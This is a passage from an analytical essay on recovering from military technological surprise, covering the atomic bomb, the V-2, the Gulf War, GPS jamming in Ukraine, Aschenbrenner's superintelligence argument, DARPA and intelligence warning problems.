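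Hasegawa's best evidence is what the Japanese government did between August 6 and 9. On August 7, after the cabinet had discussed the bomb, the foreign minister cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press the Soviets again for an answer on mediation, continuing his policy from before Hiroshima. The Supreme War Council did not meet for three days, partly because some of its military members had other commitments. It then met within hours of the news that Soviet troops had entered Manchuria. The invasion ended any hope of mediation and gave Japan's leaders a reason to surrender to the Americans before the Soviet Union could take more territory and demand a say in the emperor's future.

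Several commanders later supported this account. Toyoda told American interrogators that the Soviet attack had done more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, wrote in his diary as if the invasion had shocked him more than the bombs, but in 1949 he told interrogators that he could not say definitely which had been decisive.

The other side relies mainly on the emperor's words. On August 8, before the Soviet invasion, he told the foreign minister that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. Early on August 10, he announced his decision to the council without mentioning the Soviet Union. He gave three reasons: he had lost faith in the army's plan to defeat an American invasion, the Americans were destroying Japan with ordinary and atomic bombs, and conditions at home were getting worse.

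Japan's army had planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that Washington would offer better terms. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki later explained that the atomic bombs had undermined this plan because the United States would no longer need to land. The army's chief of staff, however, told the emperor that the Soviet attack was unfavorable but did not invalidate the plan.

Hasegawa reads the emperor's remark of August 8 differently. He thinks Hirohito still wanted to bargain through Moscow and had not yet decided to accept the Allied terms. He also thinks Soviet entry into the war might have brought a surrender before November 1945 even without the bombs, but that the bombs alone would not have. The telegram supports his reading of August 7 and 8. His claim about what each shock would have done alone is much harder to test, because the two came within three days of each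 other and the same few men reacted to both.

Fear of unrest at home may have influenced Japan's decision to surrender as much as the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did. Japan was short of food, and according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), nine months of air attack had killed about 330,000 people, including those in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack a godsend because they let the government end the war without admitting that it feared its own people.

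The bomb helped end the war quickly, and Japan had no defense against it, but we don't know whether it would have been enough without the Soviet attack, the blockade and the earlier raids.

### The V-2

Britain could not stop the German V-2 either, but survived it. The V-2 was a ballistic missile, a rocket that falls toward its target after its engine has pushed it to high speed. It arrived faster than sound, so people on the ground heard it only after it had exploded. Fighters and anti-aircraft guns were useless against it.

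Britain knew about the V-2 rocket more than a year before the first one hit London. In August 1943, the RAF bombed Peenemünde to try to destroy the research center where Germany was developing it. But when the V-2 attacks on London began on September 8, 1944, the British still had no way to shoot the rockets down.

The damage from V-2s was bearable, however. More than 1,000 of them landed in England and killed about 2,700 people. The Nagasaki bomb killed at least 12 times as many. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Brodie (1946) observed that long-range rockets had "baffled the defense" but were very expensive, given that they were inaccurate and could each strike only once.

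Allied armies could also stop the attacks by capturing the areas the rockets were launched from. In the summer of 1944 they overran the launch sites Germany had prepared in northern France. The Germans then fired from farther away, mostly from the Netherlands, until the Allied advance forced the launch crews to withdraw. The last V-2 fell on England on March 27, 1945, after more than six months of attacks.

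A defender with no countermeasure to a weapon can therefore sometimes recover by attacking what the weapon depends on. Britain and its allies could do this because they were winning the ground war and the V-2s were not destructive enough to stop them. If each V-2 had carried an atomic bomb, London would have been destroyed before the armies reached the launch sites.

### From defense to deterrence

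Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor who specialized in naval strategy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* recounts that within days of Hiroshima he stopped working on sea power and began a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited and partly wrote.

Brodie thought that before the bomb, air defenses could hope to keep up with attackers and perhaps even get ahead of them, but that they no longer could. Until then, he wrote, the military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". This is deterrence, which means persuading an enemy not to attack because it would likely suffer too much harm.

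The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes his reasoning that surprise is an essential part of the bomb's value to an aggressor, and that a state has more reason to attack if it expects no serious retaliation in kind. He concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after being attacked.

Frisch and Peierls had also recommended a counter-threat, but Brodie's version required a second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and retaliate, because a bomb that the enemy can destroy on the ground deters very little. Such a force works only if the enemy believes in it beforehand, and it protects no one once the bombs are falling. Nuclear powers still rely on it because it does not require a way to stop the weapon.

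### Four years of American monopoly

When Brodie was writing, only the United States could retaliate in this way. The Soviet Union could neither stop an atomic attack nor retaliate in kind, and it responded by spying and by building its own bomb.

In the fall of 1941, Soviet intelligence received reports on British atomic research. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets detailed information about the American bomb. Stalin made the Soviet bomb program a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima, and on August 29, 1949, the program tested a close copy of an American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the program one or two years.

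The Soviet Union had nearly four years of warning before Hiroshima but took nearly eight years from that first warning to test a bomb, so it was exposed for about four years. One test did not give it a working nuclear force, so by a strict definition the exposure lasted longer. The destruction of Hiroshima also proved to Soviet leaders that the project was worth the expense.

The Soviet Union survived those four years because the United States did not attack it. The United States came closer than any other state has to the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since it alone had nuclear weapons. Yet it could not dictate Soviet policy. Communist governments took control across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but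 supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs until 1948, and in a war the Soviet army might have occupied much of Western Europe before the bombing took effect. The threat of atomic attack was also out of proportion to most of the disputes. American leaders were not willing to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Czechoslovakia, and Stalin could reasonably assume this. Brodie had written in 1946 that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises from which wars usually develop.

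The American monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though we can't tell whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. We also can't infer from this period what a more ruthless government, or one with hundreds of bombs from the start, would have done with a monopoly.

### Three conditions for recovery

These cases suggest that a defender can recover from a technology surprise under three conditions:

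1. The first use leaves the defender able to act.
2. A countermeasure exists, and the defender can find it.
3. The defender can field it before the outcome is settled.

Germany met all three after the British first dropped chaff. The condition about timing can be written with the measure of exposure used earlier:

exposure ≤ endurance

Endurance is the time from the weapon's first use until the defender can no longer change the outcome.

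| Case | Response | Exposure | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | New defensive tactics | 26 days | About 10 days, until Germany cut off its best divisions |
| Britain and the V-2, 1944–45 | Advance on the launch areas | More than 6 months | Longer than the attacks lasted |
| Japan, 1945 | A bomb of its own | Years, by its own estimate | 9 days, with other causes contributing |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A bomb of its own | At least 4 years | Untested, because no attack came |

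Japan could still act after Hiroshima. Its government was functioning, and it had at least 700,000 troops on Kyushu, the island where the Americans planned to land. Japan failed because it had no adequate countermeasure and could not have built its own bomb in time.

Whether a countermeasure exists depends partly on how much damage each weapon does, as the example of the 20 bombers shows. A defender cannot hold out as long against a very destructive weapon, and countermeasures that would work well enough against a weaker one are not good enough.

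A threat of retaliation is a substitute for a countermeasure. It may prevent an attack, but it does not help a defender that is surprised before it can make the threat.

### Is the bomb the only exception?

Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (War on the Rocks) that technological surprise alone does not win wars between great powers. His examples are poison gas, which had only local effects in the First World War, and Japan's Zero fighter, which dominated the air for about a year until the Allies developed better tactics and aircraft. His one exception is nuclear weapons, which he says were powerful enough to force an end to the Second World War.

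The atomic bomb is a weaker exception than it looks, because the United States was already winning the war when it used the bomb. By August 1945, Germany had surrendered, Japan had lost most of its navy, and Japan's economy was close to collapse. The bombs affected when and how the war ended, but they were not decisive if a decisive weapon is one that changes the winner. They probably could have been decisive in a war between more equal opponents if only one side had a large number of them.

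The German victory over France in 1940 may be a second exception to Cancian's rule, depending on how we define a technology surprise. Cancian counts it as a surprise of doctrine, because France had more and better tanks than Germany. But the four-part definition also covers a new use of known technology, and this one defeated a great power in six weeks.

The rule also rests on a small number of wars, all fought with weapons that human researchers developed at an ordinary pace. The three conditions may explain why the rule has usually held. Most new weapons did limited damage at first, worked on principles that the other side's engineers could understand, and appeared in wars that lasted for years. A weapon that broke any one of these patterns could be decisive without being nuclear. Cancian allows for this possibility with cyberattacks. He writes that they could prove as destructive as nuclear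 or chemical weapons, or merely useful, because nobody has yet tested their effects in a major war.

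## Why did precision-guided weapons succeed when their targets could see them coming?

In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost very few soldiers. Many observers credited precision-guided munitions. Unlike the atomic bomb, these weapons were not secret. Iraq had years to prepare for them and still suffered a one-sided defeat.

### Nineteen years of notice

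The United States used laser-guided bombs on a large scale against North Vietnam in 1972. An aircrew shines a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose steers it toward the reflected light. That May, aircraft used these bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which American pilots had failed to destroy in hundreds of sorties during the 1960s.

The defense analysts Bloomgarden and Conetta compared what it took in different wars to hit a target of 6,000 square feet with 2,000-pound bombs.

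| War and type of bomb | Bombs needed | Sorties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, unguided | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 176 | 44 |
| Gulf War, unguided | 30 | 8 |
| Gulf War, laser-guided | 1 | 1 |

If bombs scatter at random around a small target, the number needed to hit it grows roughly with the square of the typical miss distance. The fall from 9,000 bombs to 30 suggests that crews dropping unguided bombs had cut their typical miss about 17-fold (√300 ≈ 17). A laser-guided bomb corrects its course on the way down, so its accuracy depends much less on how precisely the crew releases it.

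Soviet officers understood the consequences early. In 1984, his last year as chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told the army's newspaper that long-range guided weapons and new electronic control systems could make conventional weapons almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, command networks and guided weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex".

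The Americans had built these weapons to make up for the Soviet army's larger numbers with better technology. According to American Heritage, the Soviet Union could field more than five million troops by the early 1980s, while the United States had 2.1 million, and the American nuclear advantage had disappeared by the end of the 1970s.

Iraq had no adequate countermeasure when the air attacks began on January 17, 1991. It had bought much of its equipment from the Soviet Union, and more than five months had passed since it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Counting from 1972, it had about 19 years of warning, far longer than the response times in any of the wartime recoveries.

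### Several ways to reach each target

A guided bomb is useless unless someone finds the target and passes its position to an aircraft that can survive the trip and aim the bomb. *Surprise! Strategies for Successful Military Advantages and Family Festivities*, an essay by Guida, a US Air Force officer, lists the American advances after Vietnam as a single package: new surveillance aircraft, guided weapons, stealth, and satellites for communication and navigation.

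In 1991 the coalition had more than one way to do most of these jobs. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew at night, while other aircraft relied on jammers and on escorts that attacked Iraqi radars. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the campaign by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, counted about 40,000 sorties against ground targets and another 50,000 in support, such as refueling and jamming.

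A small calculation shows why a countermeasure to one part of such a system may achieve little. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to destroy a bridge, and each has a 60 percent chance of success. If the attacker tries all three, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

If the defender blocks one method completely, the chance falls only to 84 percent. Blocking two brings it down to 60 percent.

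The defender does much better if all three methods depend on the same thing. For example, lasers and infrared sensors both need a fairly clear view of the target. GAO found that clouds, smoke, dust and humidity limited them, and that crews often had to use radar and less accurate unguided bombs in bad weather. Iraq made little attempt to exploit such weaknesses. According to GAO, it used few if any electronic countermeasures, and hardly any of its aircraft fought back.

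### What later evaluations found

Guided munitions made up only 8 percent of the munitions used in the air campaign but about 84 percent of the cost. (Another passage of the GAO report gives a ratio of 1 to 19, which would be 5 percent.) An unguided bomb cost $649 on average, compared with more than $30,000 for a laser-guided one.

GAO also checked what the Pentagon and the manufacturers had claimed about accuracy.

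| Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets | A planned F-117 strike had a 41–60% chance of hitting |
| One laser-guided bomb was enough for each target | Crews dropped at least two on every target in a sample of 20, and four on average |
| F-117s struck 37 high-value targets on the first night | Pilots reported hits on 21 of them |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles had a 98% success rate | The figure described launches and did not measure hits |

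The F-117's hit rate of about 40 to 60 percent comes from two corrections to the claimed 80 percent. The aircraft never released its bomb on a quarter of planned strikes, so the claimed rate works out to 60 percent of all planned strikes. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and removing those lowers the rate to about 40 percent.

GAO still called this hit rate highly effective and agreed that small targets took far fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones. But it could not say how much guided weapons had contributed overall, because aircraft often dropped both kinds on the same target before anyone assessed the damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that an earlier summary of the study left the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons were no better than older, cheaper systems.

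The coalition lost far less than Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops were lost, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Iraqi forces destroyed 38 coalition aircraft. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024), an essay on AI and national security, puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000 and tank losses at more than 3,000 for Iraq and 31 for the coalition.

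The result also surprised the winners. Every published forecast had overestimated coalition casualties, and the closest was too high by a factor of three. American planners knew what weapons they had but misjudged what would happen when they used them together against this enemy.

### Biddle's argument

Many analysts concluded that the war had begun a "revolution in military affairs". To them, new technology seemed able to win wars at a much lower cost (Malkasian 2021). Stephen Biddle, an American defense scholar, disagreed. He thought the technology had been decisive only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes.

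He started from the fact that much of the Iraqi army had survived the bombing. About 2,000 tanks were left when the ground war began on February 24, and crews in at least 600 of them fought back. Better American tanks could not explain the low losses either. The US Marines used tanks designed in the 1960s, without modern armor or thermal sights, yet lost fewer than the US Army did. At the US Army's desert training center, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a well-drilled opponent simulating Soviet tanks.

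Biddle argued that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. He thought poor Iraqi training couldn't explain the result alone, because earlier armies that were just as badly outclassed had inflicted much heavier losses.

His main example is the battle of 73 Easting on February 26, which US cavalry fought in a sandstorm against the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. One troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of meters away on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air raids, some crews probably mistook the first explosions for another raid and left their tanks for their shelters.

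Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer with some conditions changed. The US force had 68 armored vehicles.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi errors | 2 |
| Iraqi crews warned, but vehicles still behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Vehicles properly dug in, but crews not warned | 5 |
| Both errors corrected | Almost 50 |
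| Both errors, but no US thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, but no US thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both errors, but a badly spread-out US formation | More than 25 |

Correcting one error hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could win easily by exploiting the other. Correcting both led to very heavy American losses, even with all the same American equipment. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but change much less in a war between two skilled ones.

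The simulation covers a single battle and only two of the Iraqi errors, and Biddle acknowledged that it could not match the realism of actual combat. The errors are also hard to separate from the technology. Coalition control of the air had helped drive Iraqi crews out of their tanks, and an army under constant bombing has little opportunity to retrain. Still, careful digging and reliable outposts are useful against almost any attacker, and Iraq could have practiced both before it knew which weapons the coalition would bring.

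### Serbian decoys and dispersal

Serbian forces used such methods in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force them out of Kosovo. They scattered their vehicles among woods and villages, built dummy tanks and bridges, and switched on their air-defense radars only briefly, so that NATO aircraft had little time to find them. On the fourth night they shot down an F-117 with a 1960s missile system. Crane (2026), a US Army historian, lists the Serbs' passive defenses among the technological surprises the US Air Force has suffered. He also blames the victory of 1991 for making Americans see themselves as "ten feet tall".

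Because many of the missile launchers survived, NATO aircraft mostly stayed at medium and high altitude. Flying higher protected the crews but made targets harder to identify, a tradeoff GAO had also found in Iraq. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks, then revised this to 93 hits. American investigators who searched Kosovo after the war found only 14 wrecked tanks, though the Serbs may have removed some.

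Serbia withdrew from Kosovo even though its decoys may have saved much of its army. It could hide tanks but not power stations, refineries or large bridges, which NATO also bombed. The loss of Russian diplomatic support and the threat of a ground invasion probably also influenced the decision.

### Jamming in Ukraine

After 1991, the United States fitted many of its weapons with GPS receivers, which work through cloud and smoke. But a GPS satellite's signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a jammer can drown it out with noise or imitate it with a false signal (spoofing). GAO reported in 1997 that some experts already worried about jamming of the GPS-guided Tomahawk, so the countermeasure was as foreseeable as the weapons had been.

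Russia jammed GPS on a large scale in Ukraine. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that the hit rate of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell supplied by the United States, fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August. The average number of shells needed for each hit therefore rose from about two to about 17. The figures come from records of nearly 3,000 shells, although the data for the later months are incomplete. Ukraine stopped using some types of Western guided weapons after their effectiveness collapsed, according to The Washington Post. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents showing that US officials were also worried about jamming of the JDAM-ER, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided glide bomb.

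Ukraine jammed Russian guided bombs in the same way. EurAsian Times reported that by early 2025 a prominent Russian military blogger was complaining that the bombs "do not hit". Russia responded with antennas made of several elements, which can distinguish a satellite's signal from a jammer's. The first versions had four elements, but Russia now widely uses versions with 16, sometimes fitting two to a bomb.

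UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports a satellite image study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, which measured how often Russian bombs hit the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter. In one area in 2025, bombs struck the tree lines only 1.3 times as often as they would have by chance. In another area in 2026, the figure ranged from almost 2 to about 3.5. If tree lines covered a tenth of the ground in both areas, they would have received 13 percent of the bombs in the first and about 20 to 35 percent in the second.

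The study compared two places and did not measure how often bombs hit the points their crews had chosen. The recovery may not last. UNIAN's *РЭБ не справляется* reports that accuracy declined somewhat between May and July 2026, and the researchers think Ukrainian jammers may have been adapting.

Jamming has been most effective against weapons that depend heavily on one signal, and a second sensor can restore much of their accuracy. *Jamming doesn't stop Russia hitting bridges* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine jams satellite navigation across the country during air-raid alerts, yet Russian Iskander ballistic missiles still hit bridges. A Ukrainian expert attributes this to a radar that scans the target area in the last seconds of flight. However, Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* describes a Ukrainian jamming unit that says it used false signals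 to send two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro River, though the article notes that it can be hard to tell jamming from an ordinary malfunction.

Precision weapons therefore lost part of their advantage when they were used against a capable opponent. No defender jammed them on this scale until more than three decades after the Gulf War, partly because the United States had spent most of that time fighting enemies who lacked the equipment to do it.

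### Aschenbrenner's analogy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War to illustrate the advantage superintelligence might give its first owner. By his estimate, the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks "a lead of a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would do decades of military research in a few years.

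For a lead of one to three years to be worth 20 to 30, military technology would have to advance about 7 to 30 times faster than usual. Testing and production would have to speed up too, since the coalition's advantage consisted of weapons in the hands of trained troops. In the earlier example of a ten-year weapons program, making research and design ten times faster sped up the whole program only 1.8 times. At that rate, a three-year lead would be worth about five and a half years of ordinary progress. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up factories too, but he concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down.

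The analogy does support part of Aschenbrenner's case. A state can win overwhelmingly with weapons its enemy has known about for years if it leads in many technologies at once and the enemy cannot counter enough of them. As he says, the coalition's technology was not "godlike". A defender that planned only for unimaginable new weapons could lose to many familiar ones combined.

Biddle's findings count both for and against Aschenbrenner. If technology is decisive mainly against armies that make mistakes, a competent rival should do much better than Iraq did. On the other hand, the simulations suggest that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes the defender can safely make. A large enough lead might require a standard of defense that no real army could meet. Superintelligence might also improve the attacker's planning and training, widening the gap in skill as well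 as equipment. Biddle's simulations tested only technology that existed in 1991, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely this is.

Iraq is a poor stand-in for a nuclear power. It had no nuclear weapons and no major ally fighting beside it, and it let its enemies assemble an army next door for months. The coalition also aimed only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A nuclear state that expected to lose everything could threaten to destroy its attacker's cities.

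Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by improving missile defense. The Gulf War offers little support for this. The coalition controlled the air but could not confirm that it had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher, and it identified less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities before the air campaign ended. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. If these had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 percent would have meant about three nuclear explosions. His argument about deterrence therefore depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

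*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies his view as part of a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence could easily neutralize every opponent. Under a rival "replacement doctrine", AI would take over much human work but wouldn't give anyone weapons that prevail over all others. Members of a third camp agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but expect its makers to lose control of it, so no state would gain the advantage.

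In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's dated forecasts against later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That record is little evidence for or against the military claim, because no state has yet had superintelligence, let alone a lead of several years in it.

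## Can a defender discover the new weapon first?

Iraq had 19 years to study precision-guided weapons that another country had already used. A more ambitious defender could try to discover a new weapon first. If its scientists work at the frontier of a field, they may find the principle behind the weapon early enough for engineers to design a specific defense.

Suppose a countermeasure takes 24 months to field. A defender that first learns of a weapon from a test six months before its first use will be exposed for 18 months. If the defender's laboratory had found the principle behind the weapon 30 months before its first use, the countermeasure would have been ready six months early.

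### Sputnik and ARPA

The United States has tried to prevent surprise in this way since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Lehman (2016) points out in *"Sputnik-like" Events* that experts had expected the launch. Moscow had announced that it would try to launch a satellite, and Sputnik had no immediate military use. The launch shocked Americans because their government had led them to expect that the United States would be first.

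The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957, when the rocket blew up on the launch pad. The US Army then launched a satellite on January 31, 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The Army could respond so quickly only because it had kept working on its own rocket after Washington ordered it to stop.

Early in 1958, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). According to Van Atta, its mission was to keep the United States ahead in military uses of advanced technology and to prevent technological surprise. The government also founded NASA, paid for more science education and sped up its program to put nuclear missiles on submarines.

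ARPA soon lost most of its space work to NASA. An anniversary publication, *DARPA*, recounts that the agency then focused on missile defense and detecting nuclear tests for about 15 years. It also ran AGILE, a decade-long program for the war in Vietnam that the publication calls naive and poorly managed. In the early 1960s, the agency began smaller programs aimed at preventing surprise, in fields such as materials science.

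ARPA's best-known achievements, including stealth aircraft and the computer network ARPANET, are good evidence that a government agency can work at the frontier of research, but weaker evidence that it can discover a weapon before a rival does. The United States used stealth to surprise other countries. More research would not have prevented the shock of Sputnik, because experts already knew a satellite was coming.

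### Recognizing the evidence

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, argued in his essay in Air University Review's *Technological Surprise* (1976, reprinted in 1978) that a country should "get there first" in frontier research so that it can understand what an adversary is doing from fragmentary evidence. For example, Frisch and Peierls had worked out what an atomic bomb would require, so they could advise Britain to watch for German purchases of uranium, which might have meant nothing to anyone else.

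Discovering a new weapon first was one of seven steps that Heilmeier recommended. He also wanted intelligence to arrive early enough to act on, and commanders, military scientists, companies and universities to cooperate more closely. His other steps help even when nobody has foreseen the weapon. They were to prepare an orderly way to respond, make tactics and training flexible, and keep several options open. The United States, for instance, kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that a breakthrough against one would not disable its whole nuclear force.

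Heilmeier had little confidence in forecasts. A 1937 American study missed radar, jet engines and nuclear weapons, all of which were in use within 20 years. The forecasters could hardly have predicted nuclear weapons, because nobody had yet discovered fission. But British scientists had demonstrated radar two years before the study and kept it secret. A 1945 study missed intercontinental missiles, human spaceflight and solid-state electronics.

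He nevertheless listed ten areas where a surprise might be decisive, including tracking quiet submarines at long range and a missile defense that let nothing through. Hendrycks and colleagues named very similar capabilities in 2025. So for half a century, military planners have been able to describe some dangerous breakthroughs but not to say when, or whether, anyone would achieve them.

### An office for warnings

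The Defense Science Board tried to solve a different problem. Leaders had no organized way to decide which of many warnings to act on. After the board's 2008 study, John, Stein and their colleagues proposed a Capability Assessment, Warning, and Response Office that would report to the secretary of defense.

The office would first scan research around the world for possible threats and pick out the few most worrying. It would then use simulations, experiments or prototypes to study how an adversary might use each one, and compare the result with what US forces could already handle. Where it found a gap, it would give the secretary a choice of responses with rough costs and schedules. Red teams, which think and act like the enemy, would challenge the work throughout.

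The board wanted a protected budget for the office because it expected much of the Pentagon to try to marginalize the office. An organization that regularly reports weaknesses in expensive programs makes enemies among the people who run them.

The board's model was the Navy's program for protecting its missile submarines, which had been running for more than 35 years. The program's staff study every technically feasible way to find or attack the submarines, including methods that no adversary is known to have. They can see secret information that the military normally keeps in separate compartments. Their search is greatly narrowed because they only have to imagine the ways one important system could fail, rather than every weapon that science might produce.

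The board lists 18 past surprises and identifies only one, the arrival of much quieter Soviet submarines, as a capability the United States had anticipated and prepared for. A list of surprises leaves out most of the threats that someone anticipated and dealt with, so it makes the record look worse than it was.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever created the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a later directive made a group of senior officials responsible for urgent equipment requests and for reducing the risk of surprise in current or expected operations. This was a much shorter horizon than the board had in mind. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013) found that no office had the authority to deal with surprise for the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. It considered a new office unrealistic at a time of tight budgets and suggested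 giving the job to an existing Navy staff office.

In 2026 the National Academies found a similar gap in the US Army, which did a fair amount of work on possible futures but did not regularly use it to decide what research to fund. The committee recommended bringing ideas from this work to budget planners earlier. It also recommended reviewing fields in which private companies may spend far more than the army, to see whether the army should adopt their technology instead of paying for early research. It wanted the army to rehearse its response to a surprise the way soldiers rehearse an operation.

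The army has had little time to act on this advice. Staying at the frontier may also require new buildings, because the average military laboratory is more than 45 years old, according to a Pentagon review reported by DefenseScoop.

The committee concluded that nobody can eliminate surprise, but that measures meant to prevent it also reduce its effects. This is true of rehearsals and of scientists who are used to working together, but money spent studying one suspected weapon may be of little use if the rival fields another.

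### A search by AI agents

Generous and colleagues propose a much larger search. They want the US nuclear weapons laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing facility where AI agents would look for new threats and help develop defenses against them. They argue that no theory can predict the results, so the only way to know is to try. They hope for a warning after developers create a powerful AI model but before many others have one like it.

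If the facility's agents find a new way to locate submarines, the defender knows that a rival might find it too. But a failed search doesn't show that a rival would also fail, because the rival might have more computing power, better models or different data.

The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows how much each difference could matter. A rival that makes 50,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, is almost certain to find a particular method. The table gives the defender's chance under different assumptions.

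| Defender's position | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of finding the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the rival | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Less computing power | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Weaker models | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 39% |
| Essential data missing | 50,000 | None | 0% |

A defender can make up for having less computing power by searching for longer. Weaker models are harder to compensate for, and if the discovery depends on data that only the rival has, no number of attempts will help. Even a defender that was equally capable and started at the same time would discover the weapon first only about half the time. Discovering it second could still be useful, because the rival would have to build and test a physical weapon before using it.

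If both sides use AI models that tend to try the same ideas, the defender's results are a reasonable guide to what the rival will find, though less so if the rival has trained its models differently. A search that finds no weapon also goes out of date whenever developers release a better model, so the laboratories would have to keep repeating it.

The defender's one clear advantage in data is that it knows its own equipment best. The US Navy has better records of how its submarines sound and move than any rival is likely to have. AI agents could therefore do much more of what the submarine protection program already does, looking for weaknesses in systems the country depends on. They would be less useful for guessing at a weapon that came from an experiment only the rival has done.

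### Signals and noise

A defender that cannot make the discovery itself may still notice signs that a rival has made it, but it will also get many false alarms. The Defense Science Board cited an estimate that more than 600,000 scientific articles appeared in 2003. Suppose 60 of them pointed to a serious threat, and screening software flagged 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 54 important articles and about 6,000 harmless ones. If an analyst needed a week to check each flagged article, the work would occupy about 120 people for a year, and more than 99 percent of their time would go to harmless articles.

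The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. American intelligence had collected many signs of a coming Japanese attack, but they were mixed with many others that pointed elsewhere. The signs that mattered were easy to pick out only after the attack.

The board suggested tracking researchers instead of topics. Breakthroughs tend to come from small networks of innovative researchers, and analysts can map these networks from co-authored articles. But AI agents in a secret computing center don't publish articles or meet colleagues at conferences, so analysts will learn less about a rival this way as AI does more of the research.

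Intelligence services also tend to look for threats they already know about. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A service asks for information about known threats, receives it, and becomes more confident that those threats are the important ones. A fundamental surprise comes from a threat it wasn't asking about. Before September 11, 2001, Israel had held exercises for an attack with a hijacked airliner, but Bar writes that American intelligence requirements did not include this scenario.

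Bar's main remedy is to start from a hypothesis instead of evidence. Analysts imagine an unlikely but dangerous development, work out what signs it would produce, and put those signs on a watchlist. He also suggests using AI to flag trends in fields the service doesn't normally follow, and assigning some officers to argue against the accepted view. In Israel such officers later returned to ordinary posts, so they had to consider how their dissent would affect their careers.

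A watchlist can help a service look for an unfamiliar threat, but only if someone has imagined that threat. If a weapon were based on science that nobody on the defender's side understood, analysts would not know which signs to list. AI models might generate hypotheses that people would miss, but they might also generate thousands of false ones.

Someone in authority then has to believe the warning. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the worst mistakes come more often from leaders who receive warnings than from the people who collect the information. Lehman observes that busy decision-makers tend to dismiss a military technology as improbable until someone demonstrates it.

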